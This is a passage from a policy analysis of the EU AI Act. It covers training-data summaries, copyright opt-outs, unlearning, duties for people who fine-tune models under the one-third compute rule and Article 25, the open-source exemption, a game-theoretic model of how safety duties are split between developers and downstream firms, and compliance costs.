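- **Web pages.** If the developer used its own crawlers (programs that visit and copy web pages), it gives their names, behaviour and dates of collection. It also lists the top 10 percent of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
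- **Licensed data.** The developer states only whether it has licences and for what kind of content.
- **Other private datasets.** The developer names these only if the public already knows about them.
- **User data.** The developer states whether it trained on people's conversations with its model or their activity in its other products.
- **Synthetic data.** The developer names any model on the market whose outputs it used for training.

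The developer reports the total amount of data by ticking one of three ranges. The middle range for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so one developer in that range could have used 10,000 times as much text as another.

If a news site's domain is on the list, its owner can use the crawler's name and the collection dates to check whether the site had refused that crawler at the time. A novelist learns much less, because developers do not have to list individual works.

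The form also has gaps. Many developers get web pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes large snapshots of the web. These developers have to name the dataset but not list its domains. Anyone can look up a domain in Common Crawl, but they cannot tell whether the developer's filters kept its pages. A developer that used forty public text datasets of equal size would not have to name any of them, since each would make up only 2.5 percent of the total.

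The Commission hopes that companies building on a model will use the summary to judge how diverse the data are and guard against discrimination. The software firm with the hiring tool will rarely be able to use it this way, because developers must describe the data's demographic characteristics only where that information is relevant and readily available.

### How a rights holder opts out

Since 2019, EU copyright law has allowed anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content. Rights holders can opt out by expressly reserving their rights, and the law gives machine-readable means as an example for online material. They cannot opt out of mining that research organisations carry out for scientific research. A company that downloads a dataset containing a reserved work makes its own copy and needs its own legal basis,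 even if a research institute built the dataset lawfully.

Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the Code of Practice promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt, a file website owners use to tell crawlers what not to collect. They also promise to respect other widely used machine-readable signals and not to bypass paywalls. In the training summary, developers must describe which opt-out methods they and their dataset suppliers each honoured.

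Robots.txt solves only part of the problem because the website's operator controls it and may not own the copyright in what the site hosts. A photographer who sells a picture to a newspaper cannot edit the newspaper's file, and a pirate site that hosts a novel has no reason to protect it. The file also addresses crawlers by name, so a site operator who wants to refuse only AI companies must know their crawlers' names. A site that blocks a crawler used for both search and training may disappear from search results. Blocking a crawler also does not affect the pages it has already copied.

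Rights holders can instead put the reservation in the metadata of a photograph or recording so that it stays with the file, but many platforms strip metadata when users upload files. A public register could use digital fingerprints to recognise copies of a work wherever they appeared. Somebody would have to run the register and check that people own the works they register, and developers would have to compare their whole corpus with it before training.

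### Removing a work from a trained model

Before training, a developer can remove a work by deleting every copy it can find. Afterwards this becomes much harder. Training consists of a very large number of small adjustments to the model's parameters, which can be written as

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t)

where w(t) stands for the parameters before step t, g(t) for the direction in which the model's error on the current batch of text grows fastest, and η for the size of the step. Suppose a novel appears only in the batch at step 1,000. A developer could in principle save that adjustment and later subtract it. But the adjustment at step 1,001 depended on parameters that the novel had already shifted, and the same is true of every step after it. Subtracting one adjustment would not give the model that would have existed without the novel.

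To get that model, the developer would have to train again from a copy saved before step 1,000, which can cost many millions of dollars. No company could do this for each request, but a developer could collect the requests and apply them to its next model. Until then, it can train the current model further to make it less likely to repeat the text, or block matching outputs. These methods reduce visible copying but don't remove the work's influence, and researchers have often recovered supposedly forgotten text with a little more fine-tuning.

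Courts disagree about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case over song lyrics brought by GEMA, the German music rights society. It held that the lyrics were present in models that could reproduce them in response to simple prompts. A week earlier, in a case between Getty Images and Stability AI, an English court had held that an image model that stores no copies of pictures is not an infringing copy. Both were first-instance rulings, and the facts differed. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a developer that cannot remove a work from a model may be infringing copyright for as long as it offers that model.

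### How many developers have published summaries

In January 2026, five months after the duty took effect, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for published summaries of training content through search engines, model pages, compliance pages and technical reports (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found only four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-model company Bria AI. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

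They also found a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that resembled the template but lacked its title. They scored all five documents on up to 242 points for transparency and usefulness. The Swiss summary received an A and an A+, while Microsoft's document received a D and an F. Where the template asks about one type of data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

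These grades mostly measure how well a developer filled in the template. Bria scored 87 percent for transparency while disclosing little, because it reported using only licensed data, for which the template requires almost nothing. But the template is evidently manageable, since a public research project and a volunteer collaboration both completed it.

Some of the missing summaries are not yet late, because older models have until August 2027. The later deadline does not explain all the missing summaries, because many large developers had since released updated models. According to Mondaq, more than 30 companies still had no summary when the AI Office wrote to them in August 2026.

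Developers that signed the Code do not seem to be more open about their data than those that did not. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compared documentation for 39 models, 18 of them from signatories. Signatories' models scored 45.1 percent on training and data, and the others scored 51.2 percent. The comparison is rough because the second group includes more open-weight models, whose developers tend to publish more about them.

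Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 indicators in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known measure of openness. The average score in the third edition, from December 2025, was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall is partly due to changes in the indicators and the companies included. The researchers found developers especially secretive about training data, which the EU requires them to summarize.

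### The Hugging Face study

A broader study, *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, November 2026), looked at what developers write about the law on Hugging Face, where they publish their models. The researchers collected the site's public material up to early September 2026 and searched more than 4.2 million repository cards (the pages that describe a model, dataset or demonstration), a million discussions and 73 million records of changes. Two people then read and classified every match.

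Only 1,394 cards, or 0.033 percent, mentioned the AI Act in a relevant way. About 1,130 of these contained short statements, in which the owner typically claimed to comply, or made users responsible for complying, without explaining how. In nine cards, the owners claimed that the Act did not apply to them. One of them treated the Commission's indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP as if it were part of the Act.

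Users rarely accuse one another of violations either. They did so in fifteen discussions, but one person started ten of them, and other users reported some of those ten as spam. In another discussion, the developer of Stable Diffusion said it had withdrawn versions 2.0 and 2.1, partly to prepare for the Act's requirements. If other developers do the same, some older models will become unavailable before anyone documents them.

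The 0.033 percent figure does not measure compliance, because most of the 4.2 million cards describe datasets, demonstrations, narrow models or small adaptations, whose owners have no duties under Article 53. The researchers also counted only English-language mentions of the Act, and a developer can publish a full training summary without naming it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that whether a card mentions the Act does not prove whether its owner complies. The study is better evidence that Hugging Face gives its users little help with the law, and the ready-made templates and automatic checks the researchers recommend would be easy to try.

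### Technical difficulty and the wish for secrecy

Paul and Nandy (2026) argue in *Governance-as-Code* that the Act requires only a summary because nobody could document every item in a collection of a trillion tokens. The Commission gives different reasons for not requiring a list of individual works. It argues that such a list would go beyond the word "summary" in Article 53, and that it has to protect confidential information about developers' sources and how they curate their data.

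Documenting every work would be hard if it meant identifying each owner and the terms of use. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which more than 70 percent of datasets on Hugging Face and GitHub carried no licence information. A developer that downloaded such data may not know whose work it has. The Commission lets developers of older models leave gaps if they explain why the information is missing or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve.

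Searching the data for a particular work is much easier. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, lets people trace passages in its OLMo models' answers to matching text in trillions of tokens of training data. So a developer that keeps its data can usually tell a novelist whether her book is there, although a search like this would miss translations and close paraphrases.

The trade-secret objection has some merit against publishing the exact mix of sources or the filters, because these affect a model's quality and rivals could copy them. The template leaves both out. The objection is much weaker against publishing a list of scraped websites, which any competitor can visit. Companies may also worry that a detailed list would help rights holders sue them, which is understandable but is not a trade-secret concern.

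Author, publisher and music organisations complained in July 2025 that the template, together with the Code and the Commission's guidelines, did not protect their rights properly. Their strongest point is that people cannot enforce a right if they do not know whether anyone has used their work. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a domain missing from the published list, but this is voluntary and does not identify individual works. The AI Office will not check whether a developer used a particular work either.

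A confidential search would address most of both sides' concerns. A rights holder would submit a work, and the developer or an independent body would confirm whether it was in the training data, without revealing anything else. Developers could limit the cost by answering requests in bulk through collecting societies. Requiring developers to offer this search would take a change to the template or the law.

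### Training outside the Union

The summary has to cover all the training data, wherever the developer collected them. It is unsettled whether the EU's copyright rules also apply to data collected anywhere. Article 53 requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' opt-outs, and Recital 106 extends this to any developer that sells a model in the EU, wherever the copying took place. The stated aim is to stop companies from gaining an advantage by training under weaker rules.

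Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where someone makes a copy normally decides whether the copy is legal. American law would therefore govern copying on a server in Virginia. Getty dropped its claim about training in the English case because it could not show that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot create a duty that the article does not contain.

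Supporters of the wider reading can answer that the Act regulates access to the European market, just as EU safety rules do for toys made abroad. On this reading, an American developer training in Virginia would have to respect a French newspaper's opt-out. On the narrower reading, that developer could ignore the opt-out, train on the articles and sell the model in France, while a developer training in Paris could not.

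Even if the wider reading prevails, it mainly gives the Commission grounds to fine the developer. The newspaper would still need its own claim under national copyright law, and the Munich ruling suggests one. If a model contains copies of the articles, a company that puts the model on a server in Europe may be copying them there, even if it trained the model elsewhere.

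## Who is responsible after someone else changes the model?

A developer's safety tests and training summary describe the model at release, but customers can change it afterward. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) report in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that fine-tuning can weaken the original developer's protections, at little cost and sometimes by accident. A developer can stop serving an altered version of a model it hosts, but it cannot recall an open-weight model.

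Many companies can make such changes. Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, many of which seemed to be modified versions of others. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from about 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to about 18,000 late that year, though many of them may never have modified anything. Yet Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of concrete harm from a modified model. They suggest that causation is hard to prove, and that journalists rarely ask whether anyone had modified the model involved in an incident.

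The law should transfer responsibility to whoever changes a model after some changes but not all. If responsibility moved with every change, a recruitment start-up that fine-tuned a model on a few thousand old job applications would have to answer for a model it did not train. But the original developer would have to answer for changes it cannot see if responsibility never moved.

### The one-third rule

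Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act does not define when this happens. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

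The Commission chose a relative threshold because fine-tuning a large model takes more compute than fine-tuning a small one on the same data. A fixed number of operations would therefore have covered people who adapt large models but not people who make the same change to small ones.

The rule applies only to changes made by someone else. If the original developer trains its model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the developer keeps its duties. Fine-tuning through an API is harder to classify because the customer supplies the data, but the developer runs the training on its own servers and usually keeps the new weights. The Commission decides these cases individually and considers control of the weights potentially important, so the original developer may often remain the only provider.

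Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts it in the EU's upper tier. The threshold for a customer is

(3 × 10^25) / 3 = 10^25 FLOP.

The software firm that sells the hiring tool fine-tunes this model with 10^22 FLOP. That is about 0.03 percent of the original compute, and the firm would need a thousand times as much to reach the threshold. The firm therefore does not become a provider of the model, so it does not have to write model documentation or publish a training summary.

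Another customer uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the model, or 67 percent of the original compute, and becomes the provider of the modified model. Because the original was in the upper tier, the Commission presumes that the modified model is too. The customer must notify the Commission and take on the upper tier's extra safety duties. Its technical documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification and the new data. The guidelines contain no similar limit for the safety duties, so the customer would probably have to assess the whole modified model.

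| Customer's compute | Share of the original | Provider of the modified model? |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 0.03% | No |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 17% | No, if the customer knows or can estimate the original figure; otherwise yes |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 67% | Yes, with the duties for systemic risk |

The result in the middle row depends on what the customer knows about the original model's training compute, which developers do not always reveal. If the customer cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the legal threshold for the model's tier. For an upper-tier model that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which the customer in the middle row has exceeded.

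For other models the substitute is a third of 10^23 FLOP, which can make a much bigger difference. If the original took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a customer who knows this can use up to 3 × 10^24 before becoming a provider, while one who doesn't could become a provider at 3.3 × 10^22, about ninety times less. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore shift duties onto its customers. A customer planning a large modification would benefit from having the original model's training compute written into its contract. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, outlines contractual approaches for both developers and licensees.

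A modifier can also bring a model into the upper tier. Suppose the original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, below the threshold for systemic risk, and a customer uses another 4 × 10^24 to modify it. Because the customer has used half the original compute, it becomes the provider of the modified model. The Commission also counts the compute used to train the original, which brings the total to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the customer owes the safety duties and the original developer still does not.

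### What the rule misses

Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. Williams and colleagues cite a study of techniques for improving models after training, most of which raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute. A customer could therefore make a model considerably more capable while staying far below the one-third threshold. Weakening its safeguards can take even less compute, although the Commission lists a change in systemic risk as a reason to treat the modifier as a provider.

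The one-third criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that a small modification that removes safeguards significantly changes the systemic risk. But in its published answers to questions, it told companies that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed one third. A small firm could reasonably rely on that. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

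The Commission also concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it describes as primarily forward-looking. For now, the original developer therefore carries nearly all the duties that concern the model. The Commission moves the safety duties to those who modify a model extensively because, it argues, the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the original developer can foresee the effects of smaller changes. An upper-tier developer that lets customers fine-tune its model without considering what happens if they weaken its safeguards has probably not assessed the risks properly.

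### Article 25 and the finished product

The one-third rule determines who answers for the model. Article 25 determines who answers for a high-risk product, such as a hiring tool, and compute plays no part in it. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, though a contract can allocate the duties differently
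- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards
- changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

A firm that turns a general assistant into a recruiting tool meets the last condition. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that the change of purpose is enough, even if the firm makes no technical change to the assistant. If the firm instead builds its tool directly on a language model, it is the provider of a new system from the start. In both cases, once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, the firm that fine-tuned with 10^22 FLOP will have all the provider's duties for the tool and none of those for the model.

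Unlike the 2021 proposal, the final Act requires the company that first supplied the system to cooperate with the new provider, even though that company is no longer the provider of that particular system. The Omnibus made this duty more specific in 2026. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the earlier provider must, where relevant, supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing and validation. The software firm could use these rights to test an assistant for the career-break problem, unless the assistant's maker had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

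Article 25 also keeps Parliament's requirement for written agreements between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, including suppliers of models. Schnurr notes that this requirement has no equivalent exception for companies that forbid high-risk uses. So it is unclear whether such a company must still help when its product becomes part of a hiring tool.

The boundary is also unclear when nobody sets out to build a hiring tool. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its staff a general assistant. HR staff still rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare candidates' skills and experience. Many employers will become providers of high-risk systems if this counts as a change of purpose, but otherwise an assistant could influence hundreds of interview decisions without anyone owing the high-risk duties. Agents make this harder,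 because an agent might start comparing candidates as a step in a larger task, and Article 25 presupposes that a person or company changed the purpose.

Routine updates cause a different problem. Suppose the software firm replaces the language model in its tool with a newer version, and the rankings change. This may count as a substantial modification, depending partly on whether the firm planned for it in its original conformity assessment. Firms therefore have an incentive to describe future changes as broadly as they can. Paul and Nandy give the example of a credit-advice chatbot whose operator rebuilds its document index three weeks after the assessment. The rate of false answers on specialist questions rises from 4 to 9 percent, but because the model's weights have not changed, nobody reassesses the chatbot.

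Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. This seems worth the effort for hiring tools, since neither the employer nor the applicants would notice a gradual change.

The earlier provider may not even know that responsibility has moved. Schnurr finds no direct duty on the new provider to tell it.

### Options for regulating people who modify models

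Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI compare several ways to close the gap that small modifications leave. They focus on the EU and the United Kingdom and assume that the law already binds the original developers.

A legislature could place duties directly on modifiers, such as registering, updating the original developer's documentation, or staying within the limits of the developer's safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough). The regulator could then act against the person who made a dangerous change. Honest modifiers would know their obligations, and registration would show regulators who is modifying which models. But modifiers range from individuals to multinationals, so enforcement would be expensive, and compliance costs would burden small firms most. A modifier working through an API may also be unable to detect or repair the damage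 it has done.

The law could instead require original developers to limit risky changes or plan for them. A developer might check the identity of customers before letting them fine-tune, monitor the results, list prohibited modifications in its licence, and leave a margin in its risk assessment for improvements others may make. Many large developers already claim to do some of this, and the regulator would have far fewer companies to supervise than if it regulated everyone who modifies a model.

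Under this approach, the regulator could not directly stop a modifier that ignored the developer's restrictions. A developer might also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law barred the parent company from doing. Honest customers could bear the heaviest burden, because a developer responsible for every change has good reason to forbid changes altogether or to keep extensive records of what its customers do. Most of these controls are impractical for open-weight models.

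Voluntary guidance needs no new law, and governments can use it to try out rules before making them compulsory. It might also help small firms press their suppliers for information. But it would work poorly against the worst risks, because thousands of small firms may never read it and anyone who wants a dangerous model will ignore it.

Liability law already imposes a general duty to take reasonable care, and courts can apply it to harms that no legislator predicted. A company that adapts a model for one field, such as recruitment, may also foresee the dangers there better than the original developer. But an injured person still has difficulty proving which company was at fault, and contracts that make one company reimburse the other can complicate this further. Case law also develops more slowly than the technology.

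Williams and colleagues recommend first issuing guidance, requiring original developers to account for foreseeable modifications, and monitoring for harm, without regulating modifiers yet. If those steps prove insufficient, they propose requiring some modifiers of already regulated models to register and show that the risk remains acceptable. This would apply to anyone who knowingly makes a significant change to a model's safeguards or has other reason to believe that the modification could create unacceptable risk.

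This test is better targeted than the one-third rule. It would cover a customer who used 10^22 FLOP to remove a model's protections, and exempt the software firm that fine-tuned on old job applications. It would give a regulator grounds to act against a company that openly distributes a model with its protections removed, although it would not make criminals register. The main difficulty is proving what a modifier knew, particularly since safeguards can weaken by accident.

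### The exemption for open-source models

Developers that release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. They still have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because publishing the weights reveals little about that data.

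The Commission interprets the exemption narrowly. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires large companies to obtain separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences have done for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The developer may sell optional support, but it may not charge for access to the model or require users to hand over personal data for commercial purposes. It may place proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights.

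If a model is exempt, the software firm can test the weights as much as it likes and still gets basic information about the model's limits, but Article 53 does not entitle it to the more detailed documentation on training data. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers. It exempts open-source suppliers of tools and components, but not of general-purpose models. Read literally, Article 25 may require an open developer to sign an agreement with every maker of a high-risk system who downloads its model, although it may not know who they are.

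The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so their developers owe all the duties for general-purpose models whatever the licence. The Commission also does not accept safeguards that a developer has added or plans to add as a reason to take a model out of the systemic-risk tier. This is sensible, particularly for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

### Do duties discourage open release?

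Engler warned in Brookings' *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022) that legal liability would discourage open release. He added that open developers cannot monitor or prevent misuse after release, and that a company whose product caused a disaster might sue them to deflect the blame. If fewer developers published their models, customers would depend more on models behind APIs, which they cannot examine. His most promising example of open development was Bloom, a language model built by more than 900 researchers.

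Engler was criticising the Council's 2022 draft, and the final Act addresses much of his objection. Under its rules for models, the developer of an ordinary open model has two main duties, neither of which involves monitoring users. One is to publish a training summary, which public and volunteer projects have already done. Engler's fear of lawsuits concerns liability law, which the exemption for open models does not change.

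The objection remains stronger for the upper tier. Some of its duties, such as protecting the weights from theft or correcting the model after an incident, are poorly suited to open release. A developer that cannot show its model is acceptably safe without its safeguards may have to keep the weights private. The law would then deter open release, but for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, that deterrent effect is a reason to keep the duty. The loss of research and competition would be harder to justify if the model were in the tier only because its training used a lot of compute. Its developer can contest the classification but bears the burden of proof.

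These duties fall more heavily on the company that publishes an upper-tier model than on the people who alter it. Someone who downloads the model, removes its protections with a small amount of compute and posts the result online usually does not become a provider under the one-third rule. The website hosting the altered copy can take it down, but the original developer cannot. Williams and colleagues leave open whether such websites should have duties.

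## Who pays, and does placing duties on the original developer make products safer?

EU law leaves most duties for a model with its original developer, and most duties for a hiring tool built on it with the software firm. Whether that division is sensible depends partly on what each company's precautions cost and how much harm they prevent. Engler and Renda advised following Calabresi's principle of the cheapest cost avoider. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, similarly advises policymakers that their rules will work better the more precisely they identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it.

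### The cheapest way to prevent a harm

Suppose the language model itself marks down job applicants for career breaks. The developer could correct this for €1 million, or each software firm that builds a hiring tool on the model could compensate for it with €20,000 of testing and adjustment. If ten firms sell such tools, they would spend €200,000 in total, so the duty should fall on them. If two hundred firms do, they would spend €4 million, so the developer should correct the model instead. The two costs are equal at fifty firms. Because the number of firms affects who should have the duty, there is a good reason to count a model's business users, as the EU does when it considers adding a model to its upper tier.

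The principle is easy to apply here because either side can remove the harm alone. Suppose instead that the bias comes partly from the model and partly from the firm's instruction about continuous experience, and that unfair rankings cause €500,000 of harm a year. The firm can rewrite and test its instruction for €40,000 a year, and the developer can correct its data for €60,000 a year. Either step alone reduces the harm to €300,000, and both together reduce it to €50,000.

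The total cost of precautions and remaining harm is €340,000 if only the firm acts, €360,000 if only the developer acts, and €150,000 if both do. The firm is the cheapest preventer, but a rule that binds only the firm costs society more than twice as much as having both act.

A defender of the principle could apply it to each cause separately, holding the developer responsible for the training data and the firm for the instruction. That works if a regulator can tell the causes apart, which is hard when each company holds part of the evidence. It also assumes that a duty on one company does not change what the other does. Benjamin Laufer, who studies information science at Cornell Tech, disputes this in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* He argues that if food law required only restaurants to inspect their ingredients, suppliers might relax their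 own checks. He concludes that debates about which single actor is best placed to prevent harm "miss the point".

### A game between a developer and a software firm

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, worked out this argument as a game between a company that makes a general-purpose model and a company that adapts it. The order of moves is:

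1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the software firm, both or neither.
2. The developer decides how much to invest in its model.
3. The software firm sees the result, decides how much to add, and sells the finished product.
4. The two companies share the revenue.

Either company can also refuse to take part, in which case both earn nothing. In the published version they invest in performance as well as safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), an earlier draft with the same title, includes a simpler game about safety alone, in which the profits are

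developer's profit = s · r · b₁ − c₀ · b₀²

firm's profit = (1 − s) · r · b₁ − c₁ · (b₁ − b₀)²

where b₀ is the safety of the model when it leaves the developer, b₁ is the safety of the finished product, r is the revenue that each unit of safety brings in, and s is the developer's share of that revenue. The costs of safety work are c₀ for the developer and c₁ for the firm. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last.

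In the simplest case, r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without a rule, the firm adds safety until the next small improvement would cost more than its half of the extra revenue, which happens at 0.25. The developer also adds 0.25 for the same reason. The product's safety reaches 0.5, and each company earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the software firm to reach 0.4, which is less than the product already achieves. The developer still earns 0.1875 if it carries on as before. If it does no safety work, the firm must reach 0.4 alone, and the developer earns half the revenue, 0.2, at no cost. The developer therefore stops its safety work. The firm earns 0.2 − 0.4² = 0.04, so it stays in the market, and the product is less safe than it was without the rule.

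The same formulas give the results for other rules:

| Minimum safety level | Safety of the model | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the firm only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 for the developer only | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 1 for the firm only | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the firm | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

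A safety floor of 0.4 on the developer works much better than the same floor on the firm, because the firm still adds its usual 0.25. A strict rule on the firm alone also produces a safe product, but the developer contributes only enough to keep the firm in business and takes all the profit. Laufer and colleagues found in their 2025 draft that rules for downstream firms alone often benefit the developer in this way.

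### Why duties on both can help both

With duties on both companies, the product is twice as safe as it would be without a rule, and both earn more. The companies could have chosen those safety levels without a rule, but each does too little because it pays the full cost of its own safety work and receives only half of the revenue from it.

A promise would not solve this. Suppose the developer raises its model to 0.5 because the firm has agreed to bring the product up to 1. Once the developer has invested, the firm earns 0.31 if it adds only 0.25, but 0.25 if it adds the promised 0.5. The developer expects this, so it does not invest. A legal duty on both companies makes the promise reliable, and in this example each would pay something to have the rule.

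Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game with costs of this kind, some weak rule on the downstream firm will reduce safety, provided the companies would have invested in both safety and performance without a rule. If, in addition, investing in safety doesn't change the cost of performance too much, duties can always be set on both companies so that both gain. Both results hold even if the companies renegotiate how they share revenue after they learn of the rule.

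But a weak rule backfires only within a limited range. In the example, a floor below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer earns more by continuing as before. A floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, by a quarter at most, and one above 0.5 makes it safer. Laufer and colleagues simulated games with negotiated revenue shares and also found that harmful rules fell within a narrow range and did modest damage, while a wider set of rules benefited both companies.

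### How far the game resembles the AI industry

Nobody has observed a rule on downstream firms causing a model developer to cut its safety work, and Laufer and colleagues describe their results as "theoretical in nature". They offer analogies from other industries, such as Amazon's use of delivery contractors. After fatal crashes, Amazon has argued that the contractor is responsible, although investigations found that Amazon's strict policies put pressure on contractors. The analogy makes the incentive plausible but does not show how strong it would be for AI developers.

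The proofs assume a single downstream firm, while a popular model has thousands. The published paper illustrates a case with three, and the safety-only game is easy to extend to ten identical firms. In that version, a legal requirement on the firms can still make products less safe. Without a rule, the developer raises the model's safety to 2.5, because it pays for safety once and earns from ten products, and each product reaches 2.75. If the law requires each firm to reach 2, the developer can cut its contribution to 1, because each firm can just afford to add the rest. The developer's profit rises from 7.5 to 9, the firms earn nothing, and each product's safety falls to 2.

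Competition between developers might make products safer. Laufer and colleagues suggest that software firms would choose suppliers that had invested enough in safety, so a developer that cut back would lose customers. But a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, which models firms racing to develop more advanced AI, finds that competition may lead firms to put speed ahead of safety, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The two arguments concern different kinds of rivalry, and a developer may face both at once. It could compete for careful customers such as hospitals while hurrying to release its next model before its rivals.

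The game also treats safety as a single number and has customers pay more for a safer product. An employer will probably pay more for a hiring tool that does not leak personal data, but may not for one that treats career breaks fairly, because the people harmed are applicants and the employer may never notice. If nobody pays for a kind of safety, neither company provides it without a rule, so a weak rule on the firm cannot make things worse. But the companies also no longer gain from duties on both of them, and will probably resist such duties.

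Another assumption is that the software firm can make up for whatever the developer leaves out. The firm can often filter outputs or adjust scores, but it can't make a model's weights safe to publish. Where the firm can't fix a problem, the developer has less opportunity to leave the work to it. In practice, adapting a model can also make it less safe, which cannot happen in the game. Laufer and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote to the June 2025 version of their paper, particularly for open-weight models.

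Finally, the companies in the game know each other's costs, and the regulator's standard is exact. To avoid setting a harmful standard, a real regulator would have to know how safe products would be without one. In the example, a standard of 0.3 has no effect, 0.4 does harm and 0.6 helps, but no authority can measure the fairness of hiring tools that precisely.

Despite these limits, the game is useful for comparing the positions in this debate. In the game, safety is most at risk when only the downstream firm has duties, as in Slovenia's 2021 draft and AmCham EU's 2022 proposal. Current EU law falls in between for ordinary models, since the developer must document its model but doesn't have to make it safer. If the high-risk requirements for software firms prove undemanding, the developer could leave some safety work to its customers. The American frontier laws bind only the developer, which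 never reduces safety in the game, but they cover only catastrophic risks.

### What compliance costs

The game does not show whether the real costs are large. In 2022 US officials called the proposed duties "very burdensome" without giving figures, and good figures are still scarce. There seems to be no independent estimate, based on companies' accounts, of what it costs a developer to follow the EU's Code of Practice or California's SB 53.

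The closest substitute is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The non-profit, which works on AI governance, estimated that complying with Parliament's proposed Article 28b would have cost developers of models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the total investment in each model. For a €100 million model, that is €70,000 to €1.34 million.

The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and used the estimate to argue that the EU could impose them without hindering innovation. The estimate also predates the final Act and the Code, which adds outside evaluators and detailed reports for the most capable models. If the true costs were ten times higher, they would range from 0.7 to 13.4 percent. A company could ignore 0.7 percent, but 13.4 percent might lead it not to train a model.

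In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thought that big companies could mostly comply with even the draft's most intensive requirements. This is one expert's opinion, but it seems to conflict with the claim by Meta's Joel Kaplan, a few weeks later, that the Code was "infeasible".

Besides paying for staff and tests, a developer that holds a model back for two weeks to finish its evaluations loses two weeks of sales, and a rival may launch first. Some of that delay would happen without a law, because developers also test models for their own reasons. A fair estimate of the law's cost would count only the extra work and delay it causes, which outsiders cannot easily separate from the rest.

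### The burden on smaller developers

Suppose that writing a safety framework, running tests and dealing with regulators takes twenty people who cost $500,000 each, or $10 million a year, whatever the size of the company. A company that just meets the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion in AI spending over three years spends about $333 million a year, so compliance would add about 3 percent to its costs. For a company in the top tier, which spends at least $10 billion over three years, it would add at most 0.3 percent. A start-up that spends $50 million a year would have to spend a fifth of its budget on the same work.

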